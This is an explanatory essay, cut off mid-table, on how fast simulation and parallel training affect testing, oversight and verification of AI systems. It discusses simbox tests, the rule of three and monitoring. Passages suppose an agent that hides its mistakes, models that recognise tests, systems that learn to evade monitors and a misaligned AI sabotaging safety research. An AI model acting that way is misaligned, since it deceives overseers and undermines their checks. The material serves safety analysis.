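# How accelerated training affects the testing and verification of learning systems

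## What it means to compress training time

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from practice or data rather than from rules written by a programmer. This practice can happen faster than real time. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program in Gigaflow, which simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At that rate, a program can accumulate about 7,000 years of driving in a week, while the engineers who have to judge the result still have only a week.

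Compressing training time can leave people less opportunity to observe, test, correct and verify a system before anyone relies on it, but this is not inevitable. A simulator that speeds up training can also speed up testing. However, people still read logs at the same speed, and some faults may appear only after enough real time has passed.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes for the developers and the outside world. Experience time, which some authors call subjective time, is how long the learner's activity or data would take at human or real-world pace. The speed ratio is experience time divided by wall-clock time, and is about 368,000 for Gigaflow.

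Experience time measures only the quantity of experience. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with another fast simulator, but the resulting models did not perform as well as the original.

### How training works

The models discussed here are large networks of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, this way on 300 billion tokens. The model takes no actions during pre-training, and the text does not change in response to its predictions.

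In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring actions more likely. One attempt from start to score is called an episode, which might be an attempt at a coding problem or a whole match of a video game. Developers of language models commonly run reinforcement learning after pre-training.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, is the best-known older example of a system getting years of practice per day. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it trained by playing against itself, with the newest version on both sides in 80% of games and an older version as the opponent in the rest. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten calendar months, an average of 250 years for each of the 180 days on which the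 system trained. Restarts and reversions account for the other days. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point during its training. Berner and colleagues sent new weights to the game-playing machines every 32 updates, which was about once a minute with an update roughly every two seconds. Strictly speaking, each version is a different system. A test of one is only indirect evidence about the next, though it is usually decent evidence when the two are a minute apart.

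### Four things that go by the name of acceleration

The simplest way to compress training time is to use a simulator that runs faster than real time. In *SmallSatSim*, Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of a simulator for small free-flying spacecraft. With a single craft, it simulated 225 seconds of flight per wall-clock second.

They then ran 4,096 copies on the same GPU. Each copy slowed to about 134 simulated seconds per real second, but together they produced about 547,000. The speed ratio is the speed of one copy multiplied by the number of copies, but the two factors are not interchangeable. In an hour of wall-clock time, the copies produce 62 years of flight in total, but no single craft flies for more than about five and a half days. Adding copies does not increase serial time, which is the length of one unbroken run of experience.

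OpenAI Five accumulated all its years of experience by running many games in parallel. Berner and colleagues ran each game at about half real time because they could then fit slightly more than twice as many games on the machines. At 250 years of experience a day, that implies roughly 180,000 simultaneous games, none much longer than 45 minutes of play. Episodes were much shorter in *Manipulate as Human* (2025), a robot-hammering experiment that trained 2,048 copies for 11 hours, with no episode lasting more than three simulated seconds. No amount of that training would reveal a fault that takes four seconds of continuous hammering to develop.

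Running more copies of a simulation also speeds up training less than proportionally. In *FlashNav* (2026), a robot-navigation study, going from 64 copies to 1,024 made training only 1.69 times faster, because the learning algorithm's own computation also takes time. Some environments are also slow to simulate. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) needed six simulators on one GPU to reach a combined 1.11 times real time, with each running at less than a fifth of real time.

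Faster serial thought is a different matter. It means that one copy makes more decisions per wall-clock second, so a live supervisor has less time to stop the system between a decision and its consequence, regardless of how many days of testing came before. Current systems are not always fast in this sense. When Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model released in September 2026, control a simulated household robot directly, an episode took about 17 times longer than real time, and the simulation paused while the model computed its next command.

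The remaining kind of compression is shorter calendar time between versions. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes learning robust robot policies in minutes of wall-clock time, where the work used to take days. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) aims to speed up the cycle of training in simulation and trying the result on a robot. OpenAI Five changed more slowly. Its developers altered the agent or its environment about every two weeks, and moved it to a new release of the game eight days before the championship match.

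Only this last kind gives testers less time by definition. With fast simulators and many copies, the effect depends on how the developers use the added speed. If they hold the amount of experience fixed, the run is shorter and testers have less time to examine the system midway. If they hold the length of the run fixed, testers have as much time as before, but the system accumulates more experience.

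If a hundred reviewers had each watched OpenAI Five's games for eight hours a day, they would have covered 800 of the roughly 2.2 million hours played daily, or one hour in 2,700. Extending the run would not have improved that fraction, because each extra day would have added games at the same rate.

Developers don't have to watch all of the training, because they deploy only the final version and can test it directly. Much of the training history is also repetitive. The unwatched part matters when something rare in it leaves a habit that the tests fail to trigger, and the speed ratio alone isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

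### How many years did GPT-3 read for?

The conversion into years is easy for a driving simulator, since a simulated second of driving corresponds to a real one. Text has no such natural pace, but Jacob Cannell tried the conversion in a footnote to his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, which proposes testing AI systems inside simulated worlds. He assumed that GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens and that a human takes in 300 tokens a minute, day and night. He estimated that GPT-3 went through about 5,000 years of human experience in a few months, or roughly 10,000 times real time.

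The sum needs redoing:

- 300 tokens × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 365 days is about 0.158 billion tokens a year. Cannell rounded this down to 0.1 billion.
- 500 billion tokens divided by 0.158 billion is about 3,200 years, well short of 5,000.
- The token count is off as well. The datasets that Brown and colleagues list do add up to 499 billion tokens, but the model trained on 300 billion. The run went through Wikipedia more than three times and got through less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.
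- 300 billion divided by 0.158 billion is about 1,900 years.

If "a few months" means six, as Cannell's figures imply, the speed ratio is about 3,800. If it means three, the ratio is about 7,600. His estimate was too high, but not absurdly so.

The choice of human pace matters far more than either correction. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that the average young American child hears around 6 million words a year. If each token counts as a word, which is a bit generous, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens equal 50,000 years of childhood, compared with 1,900 years for a reader who never sleeps. A speed ratio for a language model therefore means very little unless the assumed human pace is stated with it.

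Reading this way also differs greatly from living for years. GPT-3 took in text in windows of at most 2,048 tokens, just under seven minutes' worth at Cannell's pace. Each update to the weights drew on 3.2 million tokens, or about a week of non-stop reading. The model processed these as some 1,500 separate windows with identical weights, so nothing in one window could affect how it handled another in the same batch. The whole run comes to roughly 94,000 such updates, each changing the weights slightly. Unlike a person, GPT-3 carried nothing forward except through its weights, and it never acted and then had to deal with the consequences. Cannell grants much of this, noting that the model is "not truly recurrent" and likening it to a small, very experienced but impaired language area of a brain.

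For a tester, this makes pre-training less alarming than the 1,900-year figure sounds. Those years consist of text, which software can search at machine speed, and contain no conduct to review. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the experience consists of things the system did.

### When testers get to look, and what they can establish

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and observing what it does. Developers can test checkpoints during training, again before internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using the model, and again before public release. The evaluation window is the wall-clock time testers have with a model before a decision to use or release it. Its length depends on the company's schedule, regardless of the training's speed ratio.

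When training continues during testing, the scores lag behind the current model. Larchenko and colleagues used an automatic program to test each new checkpoint on the household tasks with the fewest measurements so far. Their full test, ten variations of each of 100 tasks, took about 20 hours on eight machines. Late in the project, a training update took 11.9 seconds, so a run that continued during a full test would complete about 6,000 more updates before the scores arrived.

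Having time to look for problems is also of limited use if developers can't afford to retrain the model when they find one late. Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages from GPT-3's training text that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, but a bug in their filter let some through. When they found the bug, they judged that they could not afford to train the model again, so they estimated how far the overlap had distorted the scores.

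Verification goes further than testing because it establishes, by proof or by enough evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. OpenAI Five shows the difference. After the championship match, Berner and colleagues opened the system to the public for four days, reasoning that one famous win did not prove it could handle whatever the wider community might try. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Even if all those games had run to full length, they would amount to about seven and a half months of play, compared with 45,000 years of practice. This unusually open test was useful, but it did not verify anything, because nobody had stated in advance what the system had to achieve and against whom.

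Acceleration makes it faster to test a requirement stated as a maximum failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Schwartz and colleagues simulated 100 spacecraft dockings without a failure, which rules out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, they would need around 3,000 dockings without a failure. In the docking they describe in detail, first contact came after 74 seconds, so 3,000 attempts at that pace would take more than 60 hours in real time. One simulator running at ten times real time would take about six hours, and several running in parallel would take less.

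However, the bound holds for simulated dockings. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real setting, and pursuing speed tends to widen it. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*, trained a program to manage processing hardware for a mobile network. Its performance dropped when they changed only the traffic pattern, adding random noise as a stand-in for the live network.

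Driving simulators can run much faster if they don't render camera images. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the program the positions and speeds of the objects around it, and reaches 2.8 million agent-steps per second on eight GPUs (one agent-step moves one simulated road user forward by one tick). Simulators that render camera images manage tens of frames per second. A test in a simulator like *TerraZero* can show that a car yields to a pedestrian whose position the simulator supplies, but not whether a camera would have detected the pedestrian.

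## Theory and thought experiments about fast learners

Some limits on testing a fast learner can be worked out with arithmetic alone. Others depend on how minds develop, and discussion of these has relied on proposals and thought experiments, including a science-fiction novella.

### How much happens before anyone notices

The following model is a simple calculation, not a published result. Suppose a learner picks up a bad habit and the developers discover it some time later. The wall-clock time in between is the detection lag, and the experience the learner goes through in that time is:

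unreviewed experience = speed ratio × detection lag

At a speed ratio of 10,000, a lag of one day means 10,000 days of experience, or about 27 years. The same sum for some other ratios and lags gives:

| Speed ratio | Lag of one hour | Lag of one day | Lag of one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real time) | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 27 years | 192 years |
| 91,000 (OpenAI Five) | 10 years | 250 years | 1,750 years |
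| 368,000 (Gigaflow) | 42 years | 1,000 years | 7,000 years |

These figures look worse than they are, because during training developers can usually go back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. They lose only the wall-clock time since that checkpoint, so a lag of one day sets them back about a day, whether that day held 24 hours of experience or 27 years. The amount of experience matters more if nobody can tell which checkpoint predates the habit, or if the learner was acting on the outside world in the meantime.

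The formula also measures experience rather than change in the system. Each day, OpenAI Five played 250 years of games and used them to make about 43,000 updates to its weights. If each update had used a hundredth as many games, the system might have changed just as much in a day, but the table would show only two and a half years of play.

Human review is easy to add to the model. If the reviewers watch at normal pace, the share of the experience they can cover is:

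share reviewed = reviewer hours per day ÷ (24 × speed ratio)

The hundred reviewers imagined earlier for OpenAI Five would watch 800 hours a day between them. At a speed ratio of 10,000, that would cover about 0.33% of a learner's experience, and full coverage would take 30,000 reviewers.

Faster training doesn't necessarily make bad habits harder to find. Suppose a habit appears about once per year of experience, and reviewers watch randomly chosen stretches and recognise the habit when they see it. They need to watch about three years of experience to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 33 days at 800 hours a day.

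That calculation doesn't depend on the speed ratio, so the reviewers need 33 days whether the ratio is 10,000 or 100,000. With a single copy running in real time, they would need three years, because the learner would produce only 24 hours a day for them to watch. Acceleration therefore helps the reviewers until the ratio reaches about 33, when watching takes up all their available time. Beyond that point, it neither speeds up nor delays the discovery.

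As the ratio rises, the habit occurs more times before anyone can count on having seen it once. At a ratio of 10,000, those 33 days contain 900 years of experience, during which the habit occurs about 900 times.

Random sampling is a poor way to search, and software that picks out odd-looking episodes could shorten the lag a great deal. But the calculation assumes that the habit recurs at a steady rate and looks bad to a person who sees it, and either assumption could fail.

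### The rule of three

The "three years" above comes from a standard result in statistics, the rule of three, which also gave the 3% bound for the spacecraft dockings. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough independent trials, *n*, to push the chance of seeing no failure down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bound a failure rate below one in 10,000.

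Acceleration is a large and uncomplicated benefit when many copies of a system can run trials in parallel. If each trial takes one minute, 30,000 trials take three weeks in sequence but half an hour when split among a thousand copies. If each trial takes an hour, they take three and a half years in sequence and 30 hours in parallel.

Every trial has to succeed. If the system fails once, testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same bound. If the developers respond by retraining the system, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested different weights. A team that can rerun 30,000 trials in half an hour has time to retest after a late fix, but a team that needs three weeks may be tempted to argue that the fix was too small to require retesting.

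Testing a thousand copies of one checkpoint in the same situation is much closer to running one independent trial than to running a thousand. Even when the situations differ, the bound applies only to that checkpoint in the kind of situation the testers sampled, not to what the same training recipe would produce if developers ran it again. To test the recipe, developers have to count each training run as one trial, and very few can afford 30,000 runs.

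Running many copies of a system also multiplies how much it is used. If customers give the released system a million tasks a day, a failure rate just under one in 10,000 would produce nearly a hundred failures a day. To support a claim that it fails at most once a day on average, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

### Failures that take a week

Copies don't help with a failure that takes a long time to develop. The longest unbroken run that testers can observe is:

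longest observable run = speed of one copy × evaluation window

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's correspondence starts hiding its mistakes after a week of continuous work, once enough unanswered complaints have piled up. The people it writes to reply at their own pace, so the work takes a week however fast the agent can think. Testers with one day and a thousand copies would see only the first day of each copy's work. A 24-hour test, such as the one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, could not reveal this kind of failure unless the testers found a way to shorten the week.

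One way to fit a week-long test into a day is to simulate the slow parts of the setting. If simulated correspondents answer ten times faster than real ones, the week takes 17 hours. The test's validity then depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones, which is an instance of the sim-to-real gap. A simulation can also run slower than real time. At the pace of GPT-6 Astra's household-robot episodes, a simulated week would take four months.

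Testers can also start partway through a run. If they have saved the state of an earlier run on its sixth day, including the agent's notes and its full inbox, they can restart a thousand copies from there and observe the seventh day in each. But someone must already have run the first six days with a version of the model similar enough for its history to be a fair starting point. Testers could write a fake history instead, but they would have to guess which details cause the failure.

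None of this establishes how many serious failures depend on serial time. Testing copies in parallel solves most of the problem if nearly all serious failures appear within the first hour, but if many depend on accumulated history, a short evaluation window will miss failures no matter how much hardware is used.

### Whole lives in a simulated world

Cannell's 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, should be tested in simulation first. Cannell thinks a first test in the real world would be reckless, and he points out that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation. He proposes letting AI agents live out their lives in a simulated world, which he calls a simbox, so that developers can see how they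 turn out before releasing any of them.

The agents start out knowing very little and learn to cooperate and compete with others like them. At first their main drive is to gain power over their surroundings, since Cannell believes no agent becomes very capable without that drive. As they mature, the design is supposed to make them act more on what the other agents want. He therefore expects an agent's altruism score to rise and fall during development, and points out that the most altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. On this view, testers can learn little about an adult agent from an early checkpoint, so they need to test agents throughout development.

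The scoring works as follows:

- The designers steer agents into situations where their interests conflict with those of others.
- Panels of human judges, chosen at random, rate what the agents do. They can also inspect the agents' thoughts, past and present.
- The developers combine the ratings and train narrow AI programs to predict them, so that scoring can expand beyond what the judges have time for.
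- In the most elaborate worlds, one agent eventually wins great magical powers. It can then give up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or keep permanent power at their expense.

The developers could also have the losing agents in effect vote on the winners, by copying the losers out of several finished worlds and asking each which world it would like to return to.

All of this depends on the agents not knowing they are being tested. Cannell would set the worlds in a low-technology past, with magic in place of machines, so that the agents have no concept of a computer. Information would flow almost entirely out of the simulation, not into it. The agents would never see the judges' ratings, so they couldn't learn to please the judges, and in the riskiest cases only the score would leave the simulation.

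The condition also restricts the agents' religious beliefs. If they believe that a god will reward or punish them after death, they have a selfish reason to behave well, and the testers can no longer tell whether they are altruistic. Cannell admits that human societies have repeatedly developed such beliefs. The judges could look inside the agents' minds for the real motive, but he thinks doing this for every important decision may take too many resources. He would rather design worlds without divine judgement, or with gods who judge by rules unrelated to altruism. Agents that behave well because they expect to be judged pose the same problem as evaluation awareness, which researchers have since measured in language models.

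Cannell argues that testing in simboxes could require little additional computation. If developers need some number of training runs to arrive at a good design anyway, they can do all of them inside simboxes and add one final run outside. He expects simulating the world to take little computation compared with running the agents in it.

### Would a simbox work?

The first difficulty is that Cannell himself doubts that large brain-sized systems will get much serial speed-up on GPUs. He estimates that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or somewhat faster, provided they share most of their memory. An agent that needs 30 years to grow up would still take 30 years at real-time speed.

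Cannell's solution is to place a hundred copies of the same mind in a hundred worlds and pool what they learn. Together they would collect 30 years of experience in under four months, but no copy would have lived through more than four months without a break. Cannell suggests that each agent could receive the other copies' memories as dreams. That might work, but the resulting adult would have a very different history from someone who had lived with the same neighbours for 30 years. A test of whole lives should be good at catching slow developments, such as a grudge or a gradual taste for power, and the pooled version might miss them.

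By the rule of three, developers would need about 3,000 lives that all end well to show that fewer than one upbringing in a thousand ends in a selfish choice. At 30 years each, this is 90,000 years of agent time, or 90 years on a cluster running 1,000 agents in real time. Putting 3,000 copies of one promising adult through different final choices would take much less computing time. Developers would learn a lot about that adult, but hardly anything about whether the same design would turn out well the next time.

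The agents' experience may also be harder to produce than Cannell expects. Language models learn from text that billions of people have already written. Agents in a simbox can't have that text, so they need another source of conversation, books and customs to learn from, and the obvious one is a large population of other agents living for a long time. Cannell thinks a world much like a video game is rich enough, and that the agents generate their own experience by living in it. This is plausible for an agent that learns as efficiently as a child, but less so for anything like GPT-3, which needed the equivalent of about 1,900 years of non-stop reading.

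A good score in the test may not predict how an agent behaves outside it. An agent that treats fifty villagers kindly hasn't shown how it would treat millions of strangers or use resources that no village has. Some situations are also hard to simulate. Designers can use a magic potion to represent extra computing power, but they can't represent a better learning algorithm that they haven't invented yet, and an AGI that works on its own successors might find one.

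The agent that passes the test may not be the one that goes into use. The essay's low cost estimate relies on a final training run outside the simbox, with real-world knowledge. The simbox results are then evidence about the architecture, the general design of the mind, and not about the mind that people will deal with. This matters because Cannell argues that the training environment has the most influence on an agent's character, and the final run changes that environment.

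Today's language models can't be tested in a simbox on his terms, because they have already been trained on text about computers, simulations and AI testing. He says developers shouldn't try to box a highly capable system trained on much of the internet, because it might be hard to contain and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test. To follow his plan, developers would have to build their systems without the data that makes current ones useful.

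A simbox still looks like a reasonable way to compare designs. If one architecture produces tyrants in half its worlds and another in one world out of fifty, the difference is worth knowing, even if neither rate would hold exactly outside the simulation. A simbox is much less convincing as verification of a finished system.

### Raising software in real time

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010) is a novella about an upbringing that can't be hurried. It is useful because it is specific about which parts of learning run fast and which don't, but Chiang invented the events, so none of it is evidence.

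A company called Blue Gamma sells "digients", talking creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from experience. New digients need a few months of experience to make sense of what they see and to control their limbs. The company runs them at high speed during this stage, so this takes about a week. It then switches to real time for language and social behaviour, because human trainers teach these. It can only speed up this stage by employing trainers in America, England and Australia, so that lessons continue around the clock.

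Squeezing three months of a learner's five-year upbringing into a week shortens the whole by less than 5%. If some fraction *f* of an upbringing has to happen at human pace, the whole upbringing can't go more than 1/*f* times faster, however fast the rest is. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Even if only a tenth of the upbringing needed people, it could go at most ten times faster.

A few days before the product launch, one of the digients swears. Staff search their recordings and trace the word to a trainer's loud outburst three days earlier, though he had also sworn more quietly in the weeks before. They don't have time to repeat weeks of training, so they restore all the digients to a checkpoint from three days ago and hope that the earlier swearing left no impression. They also set up a program to flag such words in future sessions.

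Because the digients train in real time, rolling them back loses only three days of experience. At a speed ratio of 10,000, the same lag would have covered 82 years. The staff also have to guess how far back the problem goes, and they choose a date based partly on the launch schedule. Faster training would not remove the need to guess.

The failure that ruins the company takes much longer to appear. As the digients leave infancy, they become too demanding for most owners. Blue Gamma had kept about a dozen of the oldest ones running, hoping to see such changes before its customers did. These had been running longer than the customers' digients, but a dozen raised in one office turned out to be a poor guide to how digients would develop in the thousands of different settings where customers raised them.

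Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't help either. One owner twice restores her digient to a time when it was well behaved, and both times it develops the same bad temper. If a fault comes from a system's normal development, a rollback only postpones it. Blue Gamma then breeds a more docile type. Its developers are confident that the new digients will stay docile, but the only way to be certain is to let customers raise them for years. Too few customers want to, and the company closes.

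Chiang then has researchers copy digients that have learned to read, put them on private islands with books and educational software, and run the islands at high speed with no people present. At first the digients keep to their old routines, such as going to lessons at the usual time. Gradually the routines break down, the digients lose their skills, and every population turns feral. The researchers redesign the islands with hardships and automatic rewards. A few of the new populations avoid going feral, but none develops any advanced technology.

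The characters disagree about why the islands failed. The researchers suspect that something is missing from the digients' genome. Derek, who used to design the digients' bodies, thinks that complex minds need other minds to cultivate them. Neither blames speed itself. Speed matters because no human teacher can keep up with pupils who live through months in a week. If Derek is right, the islands would have failed even in real time without human visitors.

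A later breed in the story supports this reading. Its designers make the digients asocial and obsessive so that they will study alone with tutoring software for what they experience as weeks. These digients can run fast without turning feral, and some of them do better at mathematics than the digients that people raised. But the designers discard the vast majority as psychologically malformed, and the successes are narrow, such as one that is brilliant at puzzles but wants nothing except more puzzles.

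Another, named Andro, makes an excellent personal assistant for the man who trained him. A software company tries out copies of him, but they refuse to work for anyone else. The company tries disguising each new owner as the original one, which fools the copies for a couple of hours at most. Every test with the original owner would have gone well, because the fault appears only when the owner changes. Producing an Andro who will work for anybody takes several more years of retraining from earlier checkpoints.

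By the end, Ana, a former zookeeper who helped to train the first digients, has concluded that there are no shortcuts, and that teaching the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". Taken literally, the phrase doesn't support her conclusion. In computer science, data is incompressible if no program shorter than the data can reproduce it. This definition is about length, not time, so a computer can read an incompressible recording of twenty years in an afternoon.

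Language models have made this a serious objection. They learn a good deal of everyday knowledge by quickly reading what people wrote over lifetimes, without having to live through those years themselves. The claim is more persuasive for interaction. A learner can't replay a conversation that depends on its own replies, and a conversation with a human goes at human speed.

Chiang also allows digients to be copied once people have raised them. Raising one would still take the twenty years, but only once, and testers could then try thousands of copies of the same adult in thousands of situations. Blue Gamma would have had a much better chance of finding faults like Andro's this way, but it wouldn't have learned what the digients would be like five years later.

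Cannell and Chiang disagree mainly about whether agents can raise each other. In a simbox, an agent's companions are simulated too, so they can live as fast as it does. On Chiang's islands, the digients have plenty of company and still go feral. Cannell does accept, though, that human-controlled characters may have to guide the first generation. If they do, that stage runs in real time, and the speed of the whole project depends on how long it lasts.

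### Testing by inputs instead of the calendar

Developers who are already building powerful systems have to decide when to test them, and that decision depends on the pace of progress as well as the pace of training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the safety plans of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Two of these assumptions directly concern speed.

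People find it hard to supervise a system more capable than themselves, and machine scale and speed make it harder still. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, which they call amplified oversight. Because this takes a lot of resources, they would have a program that needs far fewer screen everything first and pass on only the most suspicious cases.

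Adding a screening program to the review model above greatly reduces the material people have to watch. If the program passes on one hour in 10,000, a speed ratio of 10,000 leaves 24 hours of material a day, which three people can watch in full. Verification is then limited by how many bad cases the program misses. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, testers would need about 300 independent, known bad examples, and the program would have to catch every one. Examples that testers make up may well be easier to catch than real ones. Shah and colleagues also warn against using the monitor's verdicts in training, because the system might learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

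The second assumption is continuity. Shah and colleagues expect no large, sudden jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. They consider it plausible that AI will automate research and development, including AI research, and that each improvement will then speed up the next. In that case, developers would have very little time to notice and respond to a new problem.

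A fixed schedule, such as a test every six months, could therefore be badly wrong. If capability grows with inputs, developers should test after each set increase in inputs, however soon it comes. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers who test at every doubling would test every six months. If growth became ten times faster, computing power would double every 18 days, and a 30-day test would still be running when the next one was due.

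A developer in that position can pause training until the results arrive, accept results that describe an older and weaker system, or shorten the test. Running more copies shortens the parts made up of many separate trials, but not a test that needs a month of continuous work in real time. A schedule based on inputs therefore eventually reaches the serial limit, and someone has to choose between waiting and skipping the test.

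Shah and colleagues propose to use AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect safety and capability research to accelerate at roughly similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets, but they don't claim to know what happens in the longer term. They expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work, and that people will have to make some decisions in a short time by human standards. They also recognise that a misaligned system, one that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, could sabotage the research it does. People would then need quick ways to check work they didn't do themselves.

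The continuity assumption is reasonable for average capability, and Shah and colleagues support it with studies in which overall benchmark performance rises fairly predictably with computing power. It is less reassuring about particular behaviours. A model's ability to tell a test from real use could improve smoothly until good test results were no longer reliable evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Testing at every doubling helps only if one of the tests can detect this change.

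Measuring inputs also poses a practical problem. Research effort is an input, and once AI systems do much of the research, it can grow quickly without any single training run getting bigger. A developer who schedules tests by training compute alone would miss this growth.

### What needs an experiment

The arithmetic in this section holds for any learner that meets its conditions. A bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate requires 30,000 trials without a failure, and a week-long test in a real-time setting still takes a week. But the formulas also need numbers that can't be found by reasoning alone, such as how often a bad habit recurs or how many failures depend on a long history.

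The thought experiments are weaker evidence because their results come from their authors. Chiang could have written that the digients on the islands founded universities, and Cannell's essay describes a simbox without reporting a trial of one. The thought experiments still help show what an experiment should vary. When Chiang's researchers set up the islands, they both ran the digients faster and removed the people. To separate the effects of speed and isolation, they would have needed a second set of islands, also without people, running in real time.

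## Experiments with fast simulators and slowed agents

A physics simulator calculates the forces on each object at one instant, uses them to update speeds and positions, moves its clock forward by a small time step, and repeats. It runs faster than real time whenever the computer finishes a step in less time than the step represents. Developers can achieve this in several ways, and each introduces its own errors into any test that uses the simulator.

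### Where the speed comes from

The easiest way to speed up a simulator is to take longer time steps. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), control programs update each robot's target joint positions 50 times a second. Between updates, the simulator takes four physics steps of 0.005 seconds for three of the robots and ten steps of 0.002 seconds for a fourth, called Gorilla. Gorilla therefore needs 500 steps per simulated second, compared with 200 for the others.

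Long time steps can cause errors when simulated objects touch. A foot moving at two metres per second travels one centimetre in a step of 0.005 seconds, but more than three centimetres in a step of a sixtieth of a second. With the longer step, the foot can be well inside the floor before the simulator detects the contact and pushes it out with a sudden large force.

*PhySA* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, found that an improvement in smoothness in one simulator did not carry over to another. To test whether the time step was a major cause, the study retrained the robot three times in the MuJoCo simulator with a step of a sixtieth of a second. MuJoCo's usual setting divides each 0.015-second step into five smaller ones, which averages out the spikes at contact. With the coarser step, these spikes dominated the smoothness measurement. A pass mark for smoothness may therefore mean different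 things in two simulators, even if the robot walks equally well in both.

Long steps can also create energy from nothing. The simplest method of calculating a step, the Euler method, treats speeds and forces as constant until the next step. For a frictionless spring that oscillates at angular frequency ω, each step of length Δt multiplies the energy by:

1 + (ωΔt)²

The energy of the simulated spring should stay constant. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a spring that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in energy over a simulated second, and one that oscillates ten times a second ends up with about 51 times its original energy. Doubling the step size halves the computation, but the faster spring then ends up with about 2,500 times its original energy. Better methods reduce the error a great deal, though it still depends on the step size.

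Developers can also reduce the computation each step needs by simplifying the physics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the choice of solver, the routine that calculates the physics, as a trade-off between realism, stability and speed. The solver determines how realistic impacts and friction are. Simulators often give a walking robot its exact joint angles and speeds, whereas a real robot has to estimate its movements from noisy, delayed sensors. A robot trained on perfect information can become unreliable without it, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal the problem.

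Running many copies of a simulator on one chip repeats its errors in every copy. If the simulated floor is too grippy, 30,000 successful trials give a tight bound on the failure rate for that floor rather than the real one. A common remedy, domain randomisation, is to vary the simulated conditions, though this only helps with properties that the developers thought to vary. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives the example of a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube while its developers varied the cube's size, the friction and the delay before each action.

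The remaining shortcut is to pause the simulated world while the agent decides. Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks do this, then jump to the next state once the agent has acted. The simulation doesn't have to keep pace with a real clock, and the agent's thinking takes no simulated time. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) measured the delay this leaves out by building a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves a real joystick. The robot took about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, to respond to the screen, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose an action.

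Some real systems allow much less time. Li and colleagues describe a controller for the plasma in an experimental fusion device. The controller had to produce each action within 50 microseconds, which severely limited the size of its network. A larger network might have passed every test in a simulator that paused for each action but still been too slow for the real machine.

### Three ways to play Breakout

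Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, added real-world conditions in two stages to see how much they reduced performance. They used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict how many points each possible move will eventually bring. The task was Breakout, a video game where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks with a paddle.

In the ordinary simulation, the agent received the game's images directly and the game paused for each decision. In the camera version, the agent watched a screen through a camera, but the game still paused. In the full real-world version, the game ran on a separate computer at 60 frames a second without pausing, and the agent sent its moves through an electronic device that acted as a keyboard.

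Zhou and colleagues trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps, then tested it on 100 games. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player. Each score below is an average over the middle half of the games.

| Version | Training time | Agent trained in this version | Agent trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.006 |
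| Full real | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

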